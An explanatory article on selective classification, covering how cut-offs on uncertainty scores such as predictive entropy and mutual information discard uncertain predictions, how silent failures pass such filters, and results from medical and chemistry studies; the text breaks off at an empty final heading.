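# Discarding the most uncertain predictions: how the cut-off works and when it hides failures

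## What it means to discard uncertain predictions

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of several classes, for example a medical scan to "healthy" or "diseased". Most modern classifiers use probabilities to do this. In networks that analyse medical images, the last step of the computation produces a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*). Two scans can therefore get the same label with very different probabilities. One may have a probability of 0.97 for "healthy" and the other 0.55, which is only slightly above even odds, but someone who sees only the labels cannot see this difference.

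Discarding uncertain predictions means using a classifier's answer only when its uncertainty is low enough. If a classifier is too uncertain about a medical scan, for example, a doctor reads the scan instead or the patient is scanned again. The practice makes sense where a wrong answer does more damage than a missing one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, found that most applications were in medicine, but it also lists loan decisions, banknote sorting and fault detection in steam generators.

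### One filter in numbers

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. Each prediction has an *uncertainty score*, which is higher when the model is less sure. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability, which gives 0.03 for the first scan above and 0.45 for the second. Predictions that score above a chosen *cut-off* are *discarded*, and the rest are *retained*. Suppose the cut-off discards the 200 most uncertain predictions, and 60 of these are wrong.

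| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 760 | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| Discarded | 140 | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

*Coverage* is the share of all cases that keep their prediction, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. *Retained accuracy*, which papers usually call selective accuracy, is the share of retained predictions that are correct, 760/800 = 95%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among retained predictions, 40/800 = 5%. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which introduced much of the field's current vocabulary, defines selective risk more broadly as the average loss on retained predictions, so a serious mistake can count for more than a minor one. The two definitions agree when every mistake counts the same.

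The 40 wrong predictions that passed the cut-off are *silent failures*. Nothing distinguishes them from the 760 correct ones, so whoever receives them will treat them as reliable. The selective risk is the chance that a prediction that passed is a silent failure. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving this figure to patients whose predictions passed. It does not apply to patients whose predictions the filter discarded.

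Discarding the 200 most uncertain predictions raises accuracy from 90% to 95% without improving the classifier. The 760 correct predictions that remain were already correct before the cut-off was set. The error rate fell because the cut-off removed 60 wrong predictions, but it also removed 140 correct ones, more than two for each error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the discarded scans. If a radiologist reads all 200 and gets every one right, the hospital errs on 40 patients instead of 100, but the radiologist has 200 scans to read. If nobody reads them, 200 patients have no answer, including 140 for whom the classifier had the right one.

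This kind of filter uses only the classifier's output, so an engineer can add it to a finished model without retraining. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a dependent rejector and note that it can be no better than the score it relies on. They describe two alternatives. In one, a separate program screens cases before they reach the classifier, which saves computation but does not use information about the classifier's mistakes. In the other, a single model learns to predict and abstain together, which may work better but usually requires retraining whenever the penalty for an error or an abstention changes.

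Papers differ in which way the score runs. Many, including Traub et al., use a confidence score, which is higher for less uncertain predictions, and keep the predictions above the threshold. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) keeps those at or below it, which is the same procedure with the sign of the score reversed. The term "coverage" is more confusing because it has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a related technique that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. There, it refers to how often the set contains the true label.

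### When the error rate falls

The method works only if errors are more common among the uncertain predictions than among the rest. In the example, 30% of the uncertain predictions are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest.

Discarding 200 of the 1,000 predictions at random removes 20 errors on average, since a tenth of all predictions are wrong. That leaves 80 errors among 800 predictions, so the error rate stays at 10%. The great majority of random draws remove between 12 and 28 errors and leave an error rate between 9% and 11%. If discarding the 200 predictions that a score ranks as most uncertain removes 60 errors, that is far more than chance would produce, so the score must carry some information about which predictions are wrong.

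The general relation is simple arithmetic. Write *e* for the error rate over all predictions, *c* for coverage and *d* for the error rate among the discarded predictions. Then

selective risk = (*e* − (1 − *c*) × *d*) / *c*

and with the numbers above, (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.05. The selective risk is lower than *e* whenever *d* is higher than *e*, and otherwise it is not. A filter can also do harm. If all 200 discarded predictions happened to be correct, the 100 errors would remain among 800 predictions and the error rate would rise to 12.5%.

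At the other extreme, a perfect score ranks every wrong prediction as more uncertain than every correct one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this perfect ordering as the ceiling for judging real filters. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the ceiling is 100% at any coverage up to 90%, because all the errors fit among the discarded predictions. Above 90% coverage, some errors have to stay, and the ceiling is the accuracy divided by the coverage. At 95% coverage, it is 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%. The filter in the example discards 200 predictions, twice the number of errors, so it could in principle have removed every error, but it falls five percentage points short of the ceiling.

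If the class probabilities were the true ones, errors would gather among the uncertain predictions. The highest class probability would be the chance that the prediction is right, so sorting by it would sort the cases by their chance of error. Silent failures would still occur. Eight hundred predictions that each have a 95% chance of being right will contain about 40 errors, and no score computed from the same information could pick them out. So the 40 silent failures in the example are not enough to show that the score is at fault. Rabanser and Papernot attribute part of the shortfall to cases where the input does not determine the answer. They attribute a separate part to ranking error, which arises when the score places predictions with a low chance of being right ahead of predictions with a higher one, and only this part is clearly the fault of the score. They trace the rest to the limits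 of the model, the finite size of the test set, and imperfect training or a change in the data.

A trained model's probabilities are estimates and can be badly off. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions that a well-calibrated model makes with a probability of 0.9, about 90 are correct. Good calibration does not guarantee a good filter, because the filter depends on how the predictions are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual recalibration methods rescale the probabilities but barely change that ranking.

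### Two sources of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the data do not determine the answer, or because the model has not learned enough to find it. The first kind, *aleatoric* uncertainty, comes from noise or overlap in the data. For example, after a thousand tosses of a bent coin, an observer knows the chance of heads quite precisely but still cannot predict the next toss. The second kind, *epistemic* uncertainty, comes from the model's lack of knowledge. It arises when a scan shows a disease absent from the training data, and often when a scan comes from another hospital's machine. More training data of the right kind reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Lambert and colleagues point out that only more precise measurement would reduce the latter.

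Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the filter removes a case from a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, either because the classes overlap there or because the model is too simple. In novelty rejection, it removes a case unlike anything in the training data. The distinction affects what to do with the discarded cases. A specialist may easily recognise a disease that is merely new to the model, but if the image itself is too noisy to settle the diagnosis, a second reader of the same image may do no better than the classifier, and a new scan is the sensible next step.

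A filter that discards ambiguous cases does not necessarily discard unfamiliar ones. The highest class probability is a natural score for ambiguity but an unreliable one for novelty, because most classifiers learn where the border between the classes runs, not where the training cases lay. A scan of an unfamiliar kind can fall far from that border, receive a probability of 0.97 and pass the filter.

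### Where the practice comes from, and its names

The idea dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read digits printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and a circuit compared the signal with the pattern for every possible character and chose the best match. Because of worn printing and electrical noise, a signal seldom matched any pattern exactly. One crude safeguard was to reject a character whenever the second-best match came too close to the best. Chow's paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), replaced such rules of thumb with an optimal rule derived from how harmful errors and rejections each were. Chow wrote that designers worried most about undetected errors, in which the machine misread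 a digit and nobody noticed.

Chow, by then at IBM, returned to the subject in 1970 with a paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. It notes that rejecting characters usually removes fewer errors than the number of characters rejected, because the machine would have read some of them correctly, as the 140 lost predictions illustrate. Each further error also takes more rejections to remove, and the last few take a great many.

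Engineers of that period spoke of a *reject option*. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term *selective classification* in 2010, and asked how much coverage one must give up to reach a given risk. They gave special attention to classifiers that must never err on a case they accept. They showed that this is possible for data without noise and a finite list of candidate classifiers known to include the correct one, if the classifier answers only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. The share of cases left unanswered then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training set. With an infinite list, this guarantee on coverage can fail, and for linear classifiers they constructed a distribution of cases on which any method that ensures zero error has to reject everything. They also noted that their optimal rule differs from the cut-off on a score that nearly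 everyone uses in practice. This difference matters when a paper cites their theory in support of a cut-off.

Deep neural networks renewed interest in the cut-off. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which applies abstention to the reasoning of language models, credits this to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who in 2017 used a trained network's highest class probability as its confidence score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they reached an error rate of 2% at a coverage of 60%, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). This error rate excludes the 40% of photographs whose predictions they discarded. It is also a lenient measure, because a prediction counts as wrong only if the true label is missing from the network's five most likely classes.

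The more general term *selective prediction* also covers models that predict a quantity instead of a class. Work on language models mostly uses *abstention*, and *AbstainGNN* (2026), a paper on classifying graphs, uses "learning with abstention" and "classification with rejection" as synonyms. All these terms refer to the same practice, so a search for only one will miss much of the literature.

*Active learning* also selects the cases about which the model is most uncertain, but it has a person label them and then trains the model on the result. Applied to the 1,000 scans, it would send the 200 most uncertain to an annotator and add the answers to the training data, in the hope that the classifier makes fewer than 100 errors next time. The filter withholds its answers on those 200 scans and leaves the classifier unchanged. Hendrickx and colleagues add that the two methods differ in how they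 treat outliers, such as the reading of a broken sensor. A filter should catch outliers, while active learning should skip them because their labels would not help the model learn. A hospital can use both methods, since the scans that the filter discards can serve as training data for the next version of the model once a doctor has read them.

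## Computing the uncertainty score: predictive entropy and mutual information

An uncertainty score of one minus the highest class probability needs only one prediction per case, but it can be low even for a scan unlike anything in the training data. Other scores use several predictions for the same case, made by slightly different models or from slightly different versions of the input. *Predictive entropy* measures the total uncertainty in these predictions, while *mutual information* measures only how much they disagree. The two scores can rank the same cases in opposite orders, so the choice between them can change which predictions are discarded.

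### Several predictions for one case

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so ends up with a slightly different solution. The networks usually give similar probabilities where training data are plentiful, but they can disagree where data are scarce because there are few examples to constrain them. Each network requires its own full training run.

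*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same scan through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. Training only one network saves time, but each scan may take 50 runs instead of one, and the network must contain dropout layers.

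*Test-time augmentation* changes the input rather than the network, for example by rotating or flipping the scan or adding noise. It works only if the changes resemble differences that could occur in practice. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods on models that combine scans, radiation doses and patient records. They point out that random noise imitates sensor noise in a scan reasonably well, but is less realistic for a map of radiation doses and meaningless for a patient's clinical data.

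Each method yields a set of predictions. The separate networks, or repeated runs of one network, that produce them are called the *members* of the ensemble. The final prediction is usually the average of the members' probabilities, and it is often better than a single member's prediction. In a study of molecule identification, *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) found that five networks together ranked the right molecule first in 13.1% of cases, compared with an average of 11.8% for the individual networks. An ensemble can therefore have a higher retained accuracy than a single network even if its uncertainty score is no better.

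### The formulas

Suppose *M* members each predict a case with *K* possible classes. Write *p*ₘₖ for the probability that member *m* gives to class *k*, and *p*ₘ for that member's whole list of *K* probabilities. The averaged probability of class *k* is

*q*ₖ = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*ₘₖ

where Σₘ means a sum over all members. The entropy of any list of probabilities, here the averaged list *q*, is

H(*q*) = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log₂ *q*ₖ

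where Σₖ means a sum over all classes, and a class with probability 0 adds nothing. The three quantities are then

predictive entropy = H(*q*)

average entropy = (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*p*ₘ)

mutual information = predictive entropy − average entropy

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, while average entropy is calculated by taking the entropy of each set of probabilities and then averaging the results. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits and ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to log₂ *K*, when all *K* classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is 1 bit. Many programs use natural logarithms, which make every value about 0.69 times as large, so a cut-off in bits can't be applied directly to their scores. For free-text answers, a variant called semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before calculating the entropy.

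Researchers usually treat predictive entropy as total uncertainty, average entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. Learning which member is right would remove the doubt if each member were sure of a different answer, but not if every member were unsure. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much this knowledge would reduce uncertainty about the label on average. It is never negative, because the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities is at least as high as the average of their entropies. With a single member, the two are equal and mutual information is always 0.

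### Three scans in bits

Suppose an ensemble labels three scans as "healthy" or "diseased". On the first, every member gives "healthy" a probability of 0.5. On the second, half the members give it 0.6 and the other half 1.0. On the third, every member gives it 0.98, but the patient has the disease.

| Scan | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
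| Coin flip (all 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disagreement (half 0.6, half 1.0) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Shared mistake (all 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

For the second scan, the entropy of 0.6 against 0.4 is 0.97 bits and the entropy of a certain answer is 0, so the average is 0.49 bits. The averaged probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.24 bits when calculated from the unrounded values.

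Lowering an entropy cut-off from 1 bit discards the coin flip first. Lowering a mutual-information cut-off discards the disagreement first and keeps the coin flip at any value of 0 or above. In practice, neither cut-off catches the shared mistake. Its mutual information is 0 because the members agree, and an entropy cut-off low enough to discard it would also discard every scan with an averaged probability between 0.02 and 0.98.

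The order affects the error rate. If 100 scans are like the coin flip, 100 are like the disagreement, and the averaged probabilities are the true ones, the classifier errs on about 50 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 35% of the total. Discarding the 100 coin flips with an entropy cut-off lowers the selective risk to 20%, whereas discarding the other 100 with a mutual-information cut-off raises it to 50%.

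### The case for total uncertainty

To minimize errors at a given coverage, the filter should discard the predictions most likely to be wrong, whether because the scan is blurred or because the model has seen too few similar scans. The score should therefore include both kinds of uncertainty.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) generalized this approach in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* and developed it further in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025). A proper scoring rule is a penalty for predicted probabilities that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by reporting honest beliefs. Each rule produces its own measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The log rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, produces the three entropy-based quantities above. The zero-one rule, whose penalty is 1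 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, gives one minus the highest averaged probability as the measure of total uncertainty.

They argue that no measure is best for every task. For selective prediction, they proved that the best ordering ranks predictions by expected loss, so the score should measure total uncertainty under the same loss as the evaluation. Accuracy on the retained predictions depends only on whether each label is right or wrong, so the matching score is one minus the highest averaged class probability, not predictive entropy.

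With two classes, predictive entropy and the predicted chance of error both rise as the averaged probability approaches 0.5, so they rank all cases identically. With more classes, they can rank cases differently. Suppose the averaged probabilities of five diseases are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 for one patient, and 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for another. Entropy is 1 bit for the first patient and 1.77 bits for the second, so an entropy cut-off discards the second patient's prediction first, even though its predicted chance of error is 40%, compared with 50% for the first.

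Hofman and colleagues checked the result with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on forest cover data. The matching score gave the best ordering for each of three penalties, and its advantage was largest for the zero-one penalty. The proof assumes that the predicted probabilities reflect the true chances of error. When they do not, a score that is second-best in theory may perform better.

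### The case for an epistemic score

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, instead aim to discard the predictions on which a better-informed model would do much better. They measure this by *regret*, the loss of the trained model minus the loss of an ideal model that knows the true probabilities. On a true coin flip, both models do equally badly, so the regret is 0 and there is no reason to discard the prediction.

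If discarding a prediction incurs a fixed loss, the total loss is provably lowest when the filter discards exactly those cases whose expected regret exceeds that fixed loss. Under the log penalty, expected regret equals mutual information. This gives a precise justification for using mutual information, but only if the goal is low regret. The supporting experiment used simulated data, and the task was to predict a number from a cubic curve with added noise. Over 3,000 trials, the epistemic score gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With few training examples, total uncertainty did nearly as well because most of it was epistemic.

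Low regret is a sensible goal when the discarded cases go to someone who knows more than the model. If specialists' time is scarce, discarding by an epistemic score reserves it for the cases that are merely new to the model, where they can help most. If they also have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history, they can help with some of the coin flips too. The coin flips that an epistemic filter retains are still wrong half the time, so a doctor who assumes that retained predictions are reliable will be misled.

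Even mutual information is the wrong measure of regret under the zero-one penalty. In the disagreement example, every member labels the scan "healthy", so learning which half is right would not change the label. The regret is therefore 0, although the mutual information is 0.24 bits. If half the members instead give "healthy" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.2, the average is 0.55, so the label is "healthy" with a 45% chance of error. Someone who knew which half was right would err 15% of the time on average, so the zero-one regret is 30 percentage points. Mutual information is also high in this case, at 0.40 bits.

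Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, joined the two goals. They looked for the filter with the highest coverage that keeps both the error rate and the regret below chosen limits, and proved that the best score is

(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic

with λ between ½ and 1. At ½ it ranks cases by total uncertainty, and at 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone. Aleatoric uncertainty never deserves more weight than epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses the true values of both, which a real filter has to estimate.

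Another argument for mutual information is that it helps to spot unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then mixed in images from other collections. They measured the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Mutual information reached 0.87 for photographs of house numbers, against 0.78 for the zero-one measure of epistemic uncertainty. Both are epistemic scores, so this comparison does not show that mutual information beats predictive entropy. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared a wider range of scores on artificially corrupted photographs in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), and found that the best one often did not measure disagreement.

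### Results from radiotherapy and mass spectra

MacRae and colleagues compared the scores on four models for patients with head and neck cancer at one Dutch hospital. Two models predicted difficulty swallowing and dry mouth six months after radiotherapy, using data on 1,205 patients, 241 of them for testing. The other two predicted survival and tumour control after two years, using data on 340 patients, 85 of them for testing. The researchers made predictions with an ensemble of ten networks, 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout and 50 altered versions of each case. They then removed the most uncertain patients one at a time until half were left.

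With the ensemble and with dropout, accuracy was higher in the retained half than in the full group for all four outcomes. For difficulty swallowing, it rose from 0.8 to more than 0.9. But only 22% of patients had this side effect, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 78% of the time. Test-time augmentation gave mixed results for the two side effects and made the swallowing model itself worse. The chance that this model ranked a patient with the side effect above one without it fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

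Entropy and the variance of the predicted probabilities tracked accuracy most consistently. Mutual information was erratic, and MacRae and colleagues advise against it for such models because random variation between dropout runs can easily swamp the small differences it measures. For example, if half of the runs give a probability of 0.68 and half give 0.72, predictive entropy and average entropy are both about 0.88 bits, and mutual information, the difference between them, is only 0.001. The evidence comes from a single hospital and from small groups, since half of 85 patients is about 42.

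The study by Jürgens and colleagues is much larger. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses, and the model picks the right molecule from up to 256 candidates. The test set held 17,556 spectra of 2,998 molecules, none of which appeared in the training data. The table shows how well each score ordered the predictions over all possible cut-offs, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. A prediction counted as correct only if the model ranked the right molecule first. The Laplace method in the last column draws random variations of the weights in a trained network's last layer.

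| Score | Ensemble of 5 | Monte Carlo dropout | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (predictive entropy) | 0.347 | 0.369 | 0.392 |
| Aleatoric (average entropy) | 0.364 | 0.373 | 0.394 |
| Highest probability | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Epistemic (mutual information) | 0.438 | 0.464 | 0.461 |

Total uncertainty beat both of its parts with every method, as theory predicts. In theory, the highest probability should also do best when only the first-ranked candidate counts, but entropy was slightly ahead. The candidate probabilities here are rescaled similarity scores, so there is little reason to expect them to match the true probabilities. When the network was a transformer instead, the highest probability did better than entropy, at 0.356 against 0.365. Both gaps are small, and the highest probability can be computed without repeated predictions.

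The stage at which the researchers measured uncertainty made a far larger difference. The model first predicts 4,096 features of the molecule and then compares them with the candidates. Total uncertainty about the features scored 0.917, which is close to random. A model can predict the features with low uncertainty and still choose the wrong candidate when several share them. A filter for a system with several steps should therefore use an uncertainty score computed on the final answer.

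Tests on photographs also suggest that making several predictions per image adds little to a filter for ordinary errors. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ranked predictions on ImageNet by total uncertainty and found a single network highly competitive with more elaborate methods, although deep ensembles were clearly better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of image. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise found little difference in detecting errors, with most methods coming within 0.014 of an ordinary network's probability of ranking a wrong prediction as more uncertain than a correct one. A single network is therefore a good first choice for a team that expects few unfamiliar cases.

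### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Using mutual information to decide between a specialist and a new scan assumes that it responds to epistemic uncertainty and not to aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty. For every method, the two estimates ranked the images in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the formulas do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

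Later work disputes the test. Paplhám and colleagues note that the true quantities may be strongly correlated, for instance when a model errs mostly on ambiguous images, and good estimates would then be correlated too. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* and propose an experiment instead. They trained models on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. They also shuffled the labels of up to 100% of the training cases, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty.

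For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, mutual information passed because it followed the amount of training data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of shuffled labels. Average entropy failed because it changed strongly with the amount of data (correlation 0.947). The separation was much worse for networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, a common way to build a classifier. Their overall separation error was 0.545 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. These results are averages over whole datasets, while a filter has to judge single cases.

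De Jong and colleagues also describe a limit built into the formulas. Average entropy and mutual information add up to predictive entropy, which has a fixed maximum. When every member spreads its probability evenly, average entropy reaches that maximum and mutual information is zero. If all members predict 0.5 for an unfamiliar scan, the scan therefore gets the same values as a true coin flip. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the correlation between the two estimates to deriving both from the same predicted probabilities. Its method trains one part of a network on prediction errors and another on ambiguity in the labels. The paper reports a much lower correlation on five benchmarks without a loss of accuracy.

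In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) replaced the outcomes in 13 real datasets with artificial ones from a known random process, so that they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and compare estimates with them. The models predicted numbers, not classes. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Whether the two estimates are too closely linked depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. For an ensemble of networks, the correlation between them was 0.36. This is 0.10 higher than the correlation between the true quantities if epistemic uncertainty means the model's expected excess error, but 0.07 lower if it means the range of answers that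 the data leave open.

For every method, the epistemic estimate followed the range of open answers more closely than it followed the excess error. The excess error also includes bias, the part of the error that remains when all members are wrong in the same way. The third scan, to which every member gave 0.98, is an extreme case. Adding members would not raise its mutual information if they all made the same mistake, and only a comparison with the true diagnosis would reveal the error.

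## How uncertainty follows from the predicted probability

With two classes, predictive entropy depends on a single number. If the averaged probability of "diseased" is *q*, the probability of "healthy" is 1 − *q*, and the formula becomes

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

Entropy is highest when the averaged probability is 0.5, and it is the same at 0.3 as at 0.7. An entropy cut-off therefore discards every case whose averaged probability lies in a band centred on 0.5.

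| Entropy cut-off (bits) | Averaged probabilities discarded |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.97 |

A cut-off of 0.5 bits is halfway up the scale, but it keeps only predictions whose highest class probability is about 0.89 or more. Near the top of the scale, a small change in the cut-off greatly changes the range of probabilities that are discarded. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) gives an approximation in natural units: entropy is about log 2 − δ²/2, where δ is the *margin*, the difference between the two highest class probabilities. When the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the margin is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.97 bits, only slightly below the maximum of 1. It therefore helps to convert a cut-off in bits into probabilities before setting it.

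With two classes, entropy and the highest class probability rank cases identically. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that the usual measures of distance from an even split also give this ranking. For any cut-off on one of these scores, some cut-off on another discards exactly the same cases. If a study reports both an entropy filter and a highest-probability filter on a yes-or-no task, the second result therefore doesn't independently confirm the first. An ensemble can improve such a filter only by changing the averaged probability.

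### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, entropy can differ between two cases that share the same highest probability. In an example from Maaz and colleagues, the probabilities of three diseases are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one patient, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for another. A filter based on the highest probability treats the two patients alike. Entropy is 1.49 bits for the first patient and 1 bit for the second, so an entropy cut-off discards the first patient's prediction first. A margin cut-off discards the second patient's first, because the margin is 0 for that patient and 0.2 for the other. If the probabilities are right, both predictions have a 50% chance of being wrong, so neither choice improves the expected accuracy.

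The scores can differ noticeably on real data. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained a network to sort photographs of the retina into four grades of damage from diabetes, two of which require treatment. They measured how often the network had placed retained photographs of those two grades in a grade needing no treatment. At 80% coverage, it had done so for 43.9% of them when they filtered by highest probability, 40.1% with entropy and 33.9% with mutual information. With only two classes, highest probability and entropy would have given the same figure.

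### The ceiling on mutual information

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy, which is never negative. When the averaged probability of "diseased" is 0.02, mutual information is at most 0.14 bits. It reaches that value only if one member in 50 is certain of "diseased" and the rest are certain of "healthy". A cut-off of 0.15 bits therefore keeps every case with this averaged probability, however much the members disagree.

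Mutual information is far lower when the members disagree less extremely. If half the members predict a risk of 0.004 for a patient and the other half predict 0.036, the mutual information is only 0.011 bits, even though one estimate is nine times the other. If half predict 0.4 for another patient and half predict 0.6, it is 0.029 bits, so the filter discards the second patient first.

The variance of the members' probabilities has a similar ceiling, *q*(1 − *q*), which also shrinks to nothing near 0 and 1. Toure and Stephens derived an approximation that links the two scores. With two classes, it reduces to

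mutual information ≈ variance / (2*q*(1 − *q*))

in natural units. Their retina test illustrates the problem with variance. The most serious grade had an average probability of only about 0.06. When they filtered by the variance of the serious grades' probabilities, the share of serious cases missed among those retained, averaged over all coverages, was 0.606, about the same as with entropy. Dividing each variance by twice the average probability lowered it to 0.285. The gain depended on how they produced the repeated predictions, however. With Monte Carlo dropout the corrected score reached only 0.419, close to the 0.425 of mutual information.

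When the predicted probability is 0.5, mutual information can be as high as one bit, but it rarely comes close. Jacob, Wieder and colleagues (2025), in *Site-of-Metabolism Prediction with Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, used ten networks to predict which atoms of a molecule take part in metabolic reactions. The highest value among 8,095 test atoms was 0.56 bits. They then removed every molecule containing a halogen, such as chlorine, from the training data. They expected values near 1 for the halogens in the test set, but the average was 0.2.

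One explanation Jacob and colleagues offer is that untrained networks give scattered probabilities, whereas mutual information reaches 1 bit only if half the networks give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1. They calculated the mutual information when the networks' *log-odds*, the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*), are spread evenly over a range. It is 0.06 bits for a range of −1 to 1 and 0.54 bits for a range of −5 to 5.

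Another experiment added a copy of each halogen-containing molecule with the halogens wrongly labelled as reaction sites, so that half of all halogen labels were positive. The average predicted probability for halogens was 0.70, and the average entropy was 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of a 0.70 probability. Evenly split labels should give a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. The results probably differed because training counted each positive case 2.1 times, which turns an even split into 2.1/3.1, or 0.68. Engineers often use such weights when positive cases are rare. The weights shift the predicted probabilities, which changes which cases fall inside the discarded band.

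### Uncertain predictions in a Parkinson's test

In *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings*, Islam, Adnan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that estimates the probability of Parkinson's disease from webcam recordings of participants smiling, tapping their fingers and reading a sentence aloud. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the predicted probability over repeated dropout runs. Accuracy was about 80% across three test groups with 320 recording sessions in total.

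In sessions with a standard deviation below 1.5 percentage points, accuracy was 87.4%. Above 4.5 points it was 66.7% (14 of 21 sessions), but with so few sessions the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 83%. Uncertainty was low for predictions near 0 or 1 and higher in the middle of the probability range. Of the predictions between 0.3 and 0.4, none fell into the lowest of the four uncertainty levels and 58% fell into the upper two.

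Part of this pattern arises because a network of this kind computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability. A given change in log-odds moves the probability most at 0.5. If dropout typically shifts the log-odds by 0.2, the probability moves by about 5 percentage points at 0.5 and 4.6 points at 0.35, but by only 1 point at 0.05. The same variation in log-odds would therefore count as high uncertainty in the first two cases and low uncertainty in the third. However, the probability does not fully determine the standard deviation, since 42% of the predictions between 0.3 and 0.4 fell into the second-lowest uncertainty level.

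The lower accuracy at high uncertainty is also roughly what one would expect from the probabilities alone. If a prediction of 0.33 is calibrated, the answer "no Parkinson's" has a 67% chance of being right. Calibration was weakest between 0.3 and 0.6, however, so probabilities in this range are a rough guide at best. Testing whether the dropout runs add anything would require comparing sessions with similar probabilities but different standard deviations.

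The system itself uses a different rule, withholding a result when the 95% interval from the dropout runs crosses the dividing line between the classes. Suppose that line is 0.5 and the interval extends two standard deviations each way. With a standard deviation of 0.045, the system withholds a prediction of 0.45 but reports one of 0.35. An advantage of this rule is that it can be centred on any dividing line.

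### Decisions at other thresholds

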